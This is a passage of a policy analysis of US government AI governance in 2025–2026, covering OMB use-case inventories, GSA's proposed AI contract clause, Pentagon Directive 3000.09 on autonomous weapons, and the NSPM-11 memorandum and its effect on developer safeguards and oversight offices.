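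OMB's combined inventory listed 3,611 AI uses across 56 agencies, which had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the 2024 total at 1,757, which makes the increase 105%. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* puts it at about 2,133, which makes the increase 69%. Part of the growth may come from changes in reporting. For 2025, OMB let agencies collectively report 20 common office tasks, such as drafting documents and summarising reports.

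Agencies labelled 445 of their 3,611 AI uses as high-impact, about one in eight, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an unofficial reconstruction of OMB's data. They judged another 110 not to be high-impact, although OMB presumes they are. The minimum practices apply only to uses labelled high-impact, so those 110 judgements deserve more scrutiny than their small share of the total would suggest.

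The deadline for the practices was 3 April 2026. FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had complied and reported the answers in *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*. The Labor Department, NASA, the Department of Veterans Affairs, the State Department, the General Services Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency had met the requirements. Other agencies were still finishing the work or had reclassified some uses, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had listed no high-impact uses of AI.

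In its April inventory, the Energy Department removed the high-impact label from two Microsoft assistants deployed at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365. This exempted both from the practices required for high-impact AI. The department did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment. The change may well have been right, since an office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But an agency that wanted to avoid the practices would have made the same change, and OMB did not require an outsider to check it.

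The FBI reported 50 AI uses for 2025, up from 19 a year earlier, and marked nine as high-impact, including facial recognition, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, acknowledged that its inventory of AI uses was incomplete because legal and policy restrictions prevented it from sharing some information.

Agencies also report on their own compliance. For each deployed high-impact use, OMB asks, mostly through multiple-choice questions, whether the agency has tested the system, completed an impact assessment and set up an appeal process. It does not ask for the test results, so an agency could give the same answer after a cursory trial as after a thorough one.

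The disclosure rules for waivers are stricter than those in the 2024 Framework. Agencies had to publish a summary and justification of each waiver by 3 April 2026. If a use was too sensitive to disclose, they still had to publish how many uses had waivers and how many requirements each waiver lifted. Some agencies set stricter conditions for granting waivers than OMB did. The National Archives, for example, allows them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review, a legal news site.

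### Purchasing rules and the GSA clause

OMB issued a companion memorandum, M-25-22, on how agencies buy AI. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* highlights the memo's terms on intellectual property, moving data between suppliers and long-term access to systems. These terms protect the government as a buyer. OMB also asked the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, to produce templates and other resources for buying AI.

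GSA went much further on 6 March 2026, when it released a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), that would have given the government a licence to use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". GSA planned to add the clause to all new and existing contracts on its Multiple Award Schedule, the standing contracts through which agencies buy commercial products, according to the law firm Venable's alert *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). The draft appeared soon after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over similar wording.

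The draft would have weakened almost every developer safeguard. Where a company's usage policy conflicted with the clause, the clause would have prevailed. It would also have barred the AI from refusing to answer on the basis of the company's "discretionary policies", which would probably have ruled out filters that enforced those policies. GSA said it was not requiring companies to retrain their models, so refusals trained into a model might have survived. But it did not explain whether such a refusal would count as a discretionary policy.

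An "eyes off" rule would also have made monitoring harder. Company staff could have read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, and they would have had to log each instance. Reviewers would have had difficulty justifying a search for signs of political surveillance under either exception.

The draft did let an agency and its supplier agree to change the licence for a particular order. But the supplier is often a reseller, and GSA made the supplier responsible for the AI developer's compliance with the clause. A reseller therefore has little reason to argue for the developer's limits.

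GSA also asked suppliers to make commercial efforts to follow the "Unbiased AI Principles", which require a model to be truthful and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". Agencies could have run their own bias tests and charged a supplier reasonable shutdown costs if they ended its contract because it failed to follow the principles.

After extending the comment period to 3 April, GSA published a new version of its proposed AI contract clause on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA pulled back from the licence for any lawful purpose, replaced a ban on foreign AI components with a preference for American models, and capped the shutdown costs suppliers might owe. The revision was still a proposal on 20 July, when *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*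 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) described it to clients of the law firm Jenner & Block.

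## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The White House's 2024 Framework left autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit developing or using weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, contrary to a number of news reports that described the policy as a ban. The directive sets out a procedure for approving such weapons, and Pentagon officials decide each case.

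### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets with no further action by the person operating it. A weapon still counts as autonomous if someone can watch it and call off an attack, provided it can attack without being told to.

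A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still track possible targets, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target. Many homing missiles are semi-autonomous. The definitions depend on whether the operator or the weapon selects the target, so a weapon with advanced AI can be semi-autonomous while a crude one is autonomous.

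The directive binds only the Pentagon and would not cover an armed drone operated by the CIA or the Department of Homeland Security. It also excludes mines, unarmed vehicles, systems that are not weapons, and cyber capabilities. So an AI agent that broke into an enemy's network and chose which machines to disable would not need approval under the directive, however little a person supervised it. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told reporters that other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

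### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The Pentagon must design both kinds of weapon to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls the word "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons, between types of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon.

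A commander can exercise human judgment without controlling each shot, by deciding where, when and why to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets. Campaigners want a stricter standard, "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch (2023), which has long campaigned on the issue, called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems of these weapons.

The directive's testing rules require a weapon to work in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. It must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for more input. But the Pentagon accepts some risk of hitting the wrong target. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", not avoiding risk by never attacking.

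### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development begins after the preliminary design stage, so engineers can do early research without approval. Fielding means operational use, so exercises and experiments don't count as fielding.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
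|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design includes what commanders and operators need to exercise it | The weapon, training and doctrine have been shown to allow it |
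| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests assess reliability in realistic conditions |
| AI | Plans are in place to follow the Pentagon's AI ethical principles | Use will be consistent with those principles |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete |

Four kinds of weapon skip these reviews and go through only the Pentagon's ordinary approvals:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises and the weapon targets only equipment
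- similar supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The deputy defence secretary can also waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the four officials who conduct the reviews may request a waiver.

### Example: a drone that hunts tanks

Suppose the Army wants a drone that carries explosives and flies for two hours. An operator marks a square on a map, ten kilometres on each side, and tells the drone to attack any tank of a particular enemy model it finds there.

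The Army first has to classify the drone. The operator has chosen a model of tank, which the directive does not count as a specific target group, and the drone will pick the individual tanks, so it is autonomous. If the operator had instead spotted six tanks on a road and sent the drone after that formation, the drone could have chosen one of the six and still been semi-autonomous. The hardware could be identical in both cases. If the Army builds in both modes, the drone needs the senior reviews.

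None of the exemptions applies, because the drone is lethal and attacks rather than defends. The Army therefore sends its design to the under secretary for policy. The hardest question for the reviewers is whether a commander who picks the area, the time and the model of tank has exercised enough judgment when nobody will look at each tank before the drone hits it. The directive leaves the answer to them. They might approve the drone for use in an empty desert but not in a town, or approve it for both.

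If they approve, the Army builds and tests the drone. In trials it attacks 100 vehicles, four of which are mock-ups of farm machinery. The directive sets no maximum error rate, so the officials conducting the second review must decide whether four mistakes in a hundred are acceptable for this use. If any of the three refuses, the Army may not field the drone.

A year after fielding the drone, the Army wants it to hunt supply trucks as well. A substantially different set of targets would require both reviews again, while a small software fix would require only new tests. The Army initially judges which kind of change it is making, and can ask a working group of officials from across the Pentagon for advice.

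Then a war starts and the Army wants the truck-hunting version immediately. The vice chairman asks the deputy secretary for a waiver, and the deputy secretary grants it. The Army must still test the drone and obey the law of war, but the senior officials no longer have to approve it. The directive doesn't define urgency or set an end date for the waiver, whereas waivers under the 2024 Framework expired after a year unless officials renewed them.

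### From 2012 to 2023

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, signed the first version of the directive in November 2012. The Pentagon amended it in May 2017, early in President Trump's first term. Kathleen Hicks, President Biden's deputy defence secretary, replaced it on 25 January 2023. Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the original, described the 2023 version in *NOTEWORTHY* as the first major update (Scharre, 2023).

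The new version grew from 15 pages to 24, adding the AI ethical principles, a flow chart showing which weapons need senior review, and the working group. Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) and other outlets that the approval requirements had not changed. Experts interviewed for Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) thought the clearer procedure would help developers of autonomous weapons, since it added no major new limits. The Arms Control Association thought the Pentagon wanted to make approval easier.

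Outsiders know very little about how the reviews have worked, including how many weapons reviewers have seen or turned down. A 2019 Congressional Research Service report, cited by Human Rights Watch, found that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official said he could not comment on individual weapons. Nine months later, officials still would not discuss which weapons they had reviewed or planned to review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

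The evidence is better on the AI principles that reviewers are supposed to check. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets, a 2021 set of guidelines that grew out of the ethical principles. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment. The office that helps staff follow the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

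GAO looked at only ten projects, some at an early stage, and was not checking compliance with the directive. But the three reviewers depend on project teams for much of their information, so they may struggle to find out who will monitor a weapon after it is fielded if the team does not know.

### The update due in September 2026

NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and review it every year after that. As of 4 December 2026, no new version appears to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or revised the directive without publishing it.

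A law for fiscal year 2024 requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain why it was made. Later laws require notice of any waiver and, through 2029, annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The committees can use this information to object or to legislate, but the Pentagon does not need their consent to change the directive.

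A week after the President signed NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a rushed update could weaken testing and limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego 2026). He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country to get the ally to close its bases to US forces.

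The Pentagon can also speed up approvals without changing the directive. On 28 September, Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons that calls for legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. It also bars the services from repeating a safety review unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. A supervised weapon that shoots down drones attacking a staffed base is usually exempt from senior review, so the reviews that Hegseth shortened are the main checks on it. Avoiding duplicate reviews is reasonable in itself, and people can die if a slow review leaves a base without a defence.

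The Pentagon wants Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command to be partly working by October 2027. The command would not by itself change who approves weapons. But the office preparing it may influence testing priorities for autonomous systems, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate proposal would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. The organisation that wants a drone in service could then produce some of the evidence senior reviewers use to judge it.

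### Software that recommends targets

The Pentagon is not publicly known to use frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose kind, in autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A language model is more likely to help officers decide what to attack, and the directive applies only to weapons.

Suppose a program recommends 80 targets an hour and one officer approves or rejects each, with 45 seconds per target. The officer approves nearly all of them. The missiles then attack targets that a person selected, so they count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review. The software has made most of the real choices, but the Pentagon could reasonably argue that the software is not a weapon.

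CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by extending the definition to any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. CSIS supports more autonomy and wants the military to start experimenting with it now, so it is not trying to slow the Pentagon down. The broader definition would not cover the program in the example as long as the officer had to approve, however cursory the approval became.

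The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, which sets out how the armed forces choose what to attack, is moving towards more autonomy. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it, and has not released the document, although it is unclassified. Bloomberg reviewed a copy and described it in June, in a story republished by NDTV. The revision describes current systems as ones in which a human starts each action, and future ones as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the revision, the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

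The doctrine also warns against relying on AI without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department ensures a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both can be accurate, because the doctrine is about future systems and the official was describing current practice.

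However, in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon said the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text does not require this, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without further involvement from an operator. If AI companies whose contracts cite the directive think it guarantees that a person approves every strike, they are relying on a practice that officials can change without amending the directive.

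### Why the directive has lasted

The directive has been in force under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and under Trump again since 2025, while NSM-25 lasted less than 20 months. The Pentagon has always decided for itself which autonomous weapons to approve under the directive, which may be why no president has abolished it.

There is some evidence for that explanation. The directive is not publicly known to have stopped any president from getting a weapon he wanted. When President Trump replaced NSM-25, whose framework contained outright bans, he ordered the Pentagon to update the directive rather than abolish it. If the Pentagon had banned autonomous weapons in 2012, an administration that wants to buy drones in huge numbers would very likely have lifted the ban by now.

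But leaving decisions to agencies does not guarantee that a rule will last. OMB's M-24-10 had no outright bans and let agencies waive its practices, yet the next administration replaced it after about a year. M-24-10 carried out an order by President Biden that his successor revoked, while the Pentagon wrote the directive for its own use. The Pentagon also had practical reasons to keep the directive. Commanders don't want weapons that attack their own troops, and with a clear procedure, developers know what they have to show to get approval.

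The directive may also have lasted because few programmes proposed fully autonomous weapons, so few officials had a reason to fight the reviews. Alternatively, the prospect of review may have discouraged programmes from proposing such weapons, which would make the directive a stronger limit than it appears from the public record. The Pentagon's secrecy about the reviews makes it hard to tell these explanations apart.

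The Pentagon's freedom to decide probably helped the directive survive, but it was not the only cause. For a developer, the directive's age is therefore weak evidence that it will keep a model out of autonomous weapons. The 2026 update tests the directive more than any earlier change of president did, because the administration wants these weapons quickly and has told the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers" to deploying AI.

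## The 2026 memorandum that replaced the 2024 framework

On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced NSM-25 and its Framework with a six-page memorandum, NSPM-11. It replaces the Framework's nine prohibitions with three short ones and leaves most of the detail to policies that agencies had to write later. It also directs agencies to remove some of the means AI companies use to enforce their own limits.

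### The last months of NSM-25

After the 2024 election, the future of NSM-25 was unclear. Trump had promised to revoke Executive Order 14110, but Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, left open whether he would rescind, replace or keep the memorandum. He revoked the order on 20 January 2025 but left the memorandum unchanged. In Just Security's podcast episode *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape* (2025), a speaker listed the memorandum among the parts of Biden's AI policy that were "so far" still in place.

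The Pentagon then began to set its own AI policy. It issued three coordinated memoranda on AI on 9 January 2026, and Hegseth gave a speech about the new agenda three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), another law firm's alert. The most important of the three for AI companies was the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). In it, Hegseth ordered officials to add standard "any lawful use" language to any contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July.

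He also wrote that the Pentagon must use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. That covers two developer safeguards, contract terms and usage policies. Hegseth was less clear about refusals trained into a model. He objected to ideological "tuning" that makes a model's answers less truthful, and he wanted new benchmarks for objectivity to be a main criterion in buying models. Declining to help plan a strike is not untruthful, so the benchmarks might not penalise a model for it.

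Much of the strategy is about speed. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and evaluation, along with contracting and hiring, among the areas where the Pentagon had to eliminate "blockers". A monthly Barrier Removal Board would have authority to waive any requirement not in a statute.

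Taken literally, the board's power extends to Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which are not statutes, although the directive reserves waivers of its senior reviews for the deputy secretary. The board cannot waive operational tests of major weapons, because Congress requires them by statute. Statutes provide much less protection of this kind when the Pentagon buys a language model as a service.

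When Hegseth signed the strategy, the 2024 Framework's minimum practices, including realistic testing, were still in force. They rested on a presidential memorandum, which outranks a cabinet secretary's order, so a board of Pentagon officials could not lawfully have waived them. Hegseth did not mention NSM-25 or the Framework. He told the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his strategy. A year earlier, that office had been writing guidance on how to carry out the minimum practices.

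Hegseth's strategy also made it easier to combine data. The Chief Digital and AI Office may order the release of any Pentagon data to cleared users with a valid purpose, subject to security guidelines, and an office that refuses a request must justify its decision within seven days. Hegseth wanted intelligence data to be handled in a similar way. Better access to data helps with many ordinary tasks, such as maintaining aircraft. But an office that refuses to share sensitive records can also act as a check on surveillance, and it now has to defend its refusal to officials whose job is to speed things up.

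### Four pillars

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) extended much of this approach to the intelligence agencies and other parts of the government that do national security work. Section 2 sets out four "pillars".

- Adoption: agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make frontier models broadly available to their staff without delay.
- Adaptation: agencies should use commercial or open-source AI from many suppliers, and build their own where commercial products do not fit.
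- Assurance: the AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, agencies must test it, and no company may be able to switch it off.
- Accountability: agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for compliance.

The memorandum defines the four qualities listed under assurance. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor and correct a system. All four concern whether the AI does what the government wants. A model that promptly obeyed an abusive order would satisfy all of them, and an agency could call a model less steerable because its developer had trained it to refuse certain tasks.

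The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" to cover malfunctions, data leaks and attacks on AI systems, but not misuse by officials. The term appears in the public text only in the list of definitions, so it may be used in the classified annex or left over from an earlier draft.

### Switching a system off

The assurance pillar contains the clause that matters most to developers. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. They must also ensure that no company can materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

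There is a good reason for such a clause. Suppose a unit uses a model to sort incoming warnings of missile attack, and the supplier's staff decide during a battle that they disapprove of the war. If they can cut off the service, soldiers may die because of a decision by people whom no voter or commander chose. A foreign intelligence service that had broken into the company could also use that capability.

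The clause applies to what a company could do, regardless of what it intends. A company that runs a model on its own servers can nearly always stop the model, so an agency that read the clause literally would have to move the model to government-controlled servers or bind the company very tightly by contract.

The clause would affect some developer safeguards more than others. It plainly bars the company from cutting off service. It probably also bars a filter that the company runs and can adjust remotely, since the filter can block requests and so "prevent use" of the system. Refusals trained into the model before the agency accepts it are more likely to be allowed, because the company can no longer control them and the government knew what it was getting. An update that made the model refuse more would need approval. A contract term against political surveillance does not by itself let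 anyone stop the system, but the company would have to enforce it in court or by declining to renew the contract.

The memorandum is unclear about whether the government can approve a company's shutdown of a system. Its phrase about knowledge and approval follows the words on modifying a system and may apply only to them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a fact sheet that accompanied the memorandum, also applies "prior approval" to disabling and degrading. On that reading, an agency and a company could agree in advance on conditions under which the company may suspend service.

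### Losing a contract

As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. The defence secretary gives the order for the Pentagon's systems, the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies' systems, and other agency heads for their own national security systems. They may end a contract for default, meaning the contractor failed to perform and may owe the government money, or for convenience, in which case the government generally pays for the work done.

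Subcontractors are covered too. AI developers often sell to the government through a larger contractor that builds their model into its own product, and they could lose that business as well.

President Trump did not define what counts as a pattern of conduct, or say how many times a company must repeat it. Unlike Hegseth's strategy, the memorandum does not mention usage policies. Most commentators still assume it targets companies that restrict how the government uses their AI, as Anthropic did when it refused to drop two limits from its Pentagon contract. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, as saying there is "no other interpretation". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, saw a broader concern with depending on a single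 supplier. She also noted that the policy must be carried out contract by contract, and said she was waiting to see what it would look like in a clause.

An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year where national security requires it, and must report it to two of the President's advisers within 30 days. Exceptions may cover urgent operations, testing, sharing threat intelligence and other critical uses. Breaking Defense cites the National Security Agency's use of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, as an apparent example.

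A waiver under the 2024 framework let an agency use AI without a safeguard that protected the public, but under the 2026 memorandum it instead lets an agency keep buying from a company that the memorandum would otherwise exclude.

### Censorship, bias and surveillance

The accountability pillar contains the only prohibitions on the government's development and use of AI. National security agencies may not develop or use it to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Their use of AI must also be consistent with civil liberties, the Constitution and privacy law.

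These prohibitions are stronger than the ones they replaced in two respects. The ban on censorship covers all censorship, regardless of an official's intent, while the 2024 Framework's equivalent covered only unlawful suppression of speech. And because the President put the bans in the memorandum itself, only a President can remove them, whereas a committee of deputies could have rewritten the Framework's list.

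The surveillance ban adds much less. It allows any surveillance that is lawful and that the right official has authorised, so its practical effect depends on existing law and how agency lawyers interpret it. The word "unauthorized" would rule out an analyst's searches on a former partner, but not a programme that the head of her agency had approved.

EPIC objected to a different phrase, the White House's reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", noting that constitutional and privacy protections also cover noncitizens who count as US persons. The reference to the Constitution and laws is not limited to citizens, so noncitizens have not lost any legal right. But an official looking for guidance on whose privacy to consider would find only citizens mentioned.

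### Compared with the 2024 Framework

| | 2024 Framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine, most of them with exceptions | Three: censorship, ideological bias, and "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance |
| High-impact uses | A general definition and seven presumed uses | No such category |
| Required practices | Risk assessment, realistic testing, independent evaluation, operator training, monitoring | Testing and training in general terms, with details left to later policies |
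| Waivers | Chief AI Officers could waive the practices for a year at a time | Agency heads may keep an excluded supplier for up to a year |
| Reporting inside government | Waivers within three days; a yearly inventory of high-impact uses | Supplier exceptions within 30 days; anything else left to later policies |
| Public lists | Yearly waiver totals and any categories that departments added | None |
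| Who can change it | The Deputies Committee | The President |
| Can an outsider sue to enforce it? | No | No |

NSM-25 also gave a civilian body, the AI Safety Institute, a part in testing advanced models. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that NSPM-11 brings this testing in-house (*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Council on Foreign Relations). The agencies may well be better at testing a model for classified work, but they will also be testing tools they want to use.

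President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which must include the Framework, since NSM-25 required it. The status is less clear for the documents that agencies wrote in response, such as the intelligence community's directive on AI, ICD 505. NSPM-11 tells agencies to update their own policies after the new central guidance comes out, which suggests that their existing policies remain in effect until then.

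As a result, the government-wide minimum practices for AI in national security systems ended on 5 June, and the replacement policy was not due for another 90 days. OMB's M-25-21 could not fill the gap because it excludes national security systems. In the meantime, officials had the law, their own agencies' rules and the general language of NSPM-11. LawAI, a legal research institute, had praised NSM-25 for backing its principles with concrete guidance that every national security agency had to follow.

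### The protest example under NSPM-11

In the earlier example, an intelligence unit wants a model to rank people at a peaceful demonstration by how threatening they seem. The 2024 Framework prohibited this as profiling if the model had only their slogans and signs as evidence. NSPM-11 has no such ban. The ranking doesn't censor anyone, at least directly, so the unit's lawyers would only have to decide whether it counts as unauthorised or unlawful surveillance.

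The unit would still have to obey the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts the records that agencies may keep on how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights. A unit looking for people who plan violence would probably rely on the Act's exception for records within the scope of an authorised law enforcement activity. The project might be illegal, but a lawyer would now have to reach that conclusion from a statute with disputed exceptions, whereas in 2024 an employee could have pointed to a one-line prohibition.

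If the model also considers arrest records, the Framework would have allowed the ranking, subject to the minimum practices or a waiver. Under NSPM-11, the unit needs no waiver because there is no list of practices to waive. The general duty to test remains, and a competent test would show that about 100 of the 104 people flagged are harmless. But nobody has to weigh that result against the benefits, and the yearly total of waivers, which might have been the public's only clue, is no longer required.

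A developer that had relied on the Framework's ban when it dropped its own would have lost that protection immediately, without any change to its contract. If it then wanted its own ban back, it would have to ask while the Pentagon was under orders to use contracts with no such limits.

### Policies due after June

President Trump set deadlines for several documents that would supply the missing detail.

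| Document | Who writes it | Due in 2026 | Is publication required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems | 3 September | No |
| Classified annex | Not stated | 3 September | No |
| Strategy for AI risk management | The director of national intelligence, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency | 3 October | The text anticipates it, after White House review |
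| Testing and validation methods | The Pentagon, through the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence | 3 October | "Where appropriate", after White House review |

It is unclear, as of 4 December 2026, whether the agencies met these deadlines. They could have issued the governance policy without publishing it, and it would still bind officials. But developers would need to read the policy to judge whether it makes their own limits unnecessary.

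The governance policy could restore much of what the 2024 framework required. The White House asked for it to be consistent with M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate" and to include reporting requirements. If the drafters followed M-25-21 closely, agencies would again have to identify high-impact uses, assess their effects and test them. The nine prohibitions would not return, because M-25-21 bans no uses outright. The drafters could also leave out whatever they considered inappropriate for secret work, which would probably include public inventories.

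The Committee on National Security Systems, one of the two bodies writing the policy, was being reorganised. A week after NSPM-11, the President signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, on the cybersecurity of national security systems. It re-established the committee under a member of the National Security Council staff, with representatives from the Pentagon, OMB, the National Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov. The committee sets baseline security requirements and oversees how agencies apply them. Its expertise is in protecting government systems from intruders, which is a different problem from protecting the public from those systems.

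The risk strategy has a similar emphasis. Its stated purpose is to ensure the confidentiality, integrity and availability of critical AI systems, which are the standard goals of computer security. A strategy could meet those goals, for example by stopping a foreign intelligence service from corrupting a targeting model, without protecting people whom the model wrongly labels as threats.

The Pentagon has issued at least one new set of AI rules since June, although it is unclear whether NSPM-11 prompted them. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September. Programmers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-written change that affects safety or security. Suppliers must also let designated authorities audit and monitor how staff use their tools. The instruction shows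 that Pentagon officials will still write specific, demanding rules for AI when errors would damage their own systems.

In October the President set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report on AI risks, including those to civil liberties. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Hegseth as a member and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as a vice chair. Michael's office runs the Barrier Removal Board. The task force's reported charter proposes examining whether AI laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Nothing reported from the charter would require an agency to tell a laboratory that officials had misused its model.

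### The offices that would catch a breach

NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying the law. They depend on other people to report violations, and the law gives some of those people a degree of independence. In 2025 the administration removed or weakened several of them.

On 24 January 2025, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. Inspectors general investigate wrongdoing inside their departments and report to both Congress and the department's head, so they are the officials most likely to uncover an abuse on a classified system. Federal law required the President to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals had broken the law but declined to reinstate the inspectors, partly because the President could have given notice and dismissed them again.

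In February 2025, Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. Military lawyers advise commanders on whether an attack or an intelligence operation is legal. The ban on "unlawful" surveillance and the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms both depend on such advice. The thousands of lawyers below them kept their jobs, and many will give the same advice as before, but they know why their superiors were dismissed.

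In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office cut by about half. Congress created the office in 1983 to get an independent view of whether major weapons work. Hegseth said the cuts would remove duplication and save money. The office mainly oversees large weapons programmes, so the cuts may have little direct effect on language models, but they leave fewer people to examine weapons that contain AI.

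In 2025 the Pentagon also moved to close the offices it had set up under President Biden to reduce civilian casualties, including the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had written into law. Staff in these offices studied why strikes killed the wrong people and helped commanders avoid repeating the mistakes. Their work would naturally have extended to errors by AI systems that recommend targets.

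None of this proves that anyone has misused AI, and new officials can be as conscientious as the people they replaced. But Congress and the press will find it harder to learn of a breach, and NSPM-11 created no new body to look for one. The Framework relied on some of the same offices, so even if President Trump had kept it, fewer independent people would have been enforcing it.

### The case for the memorandum

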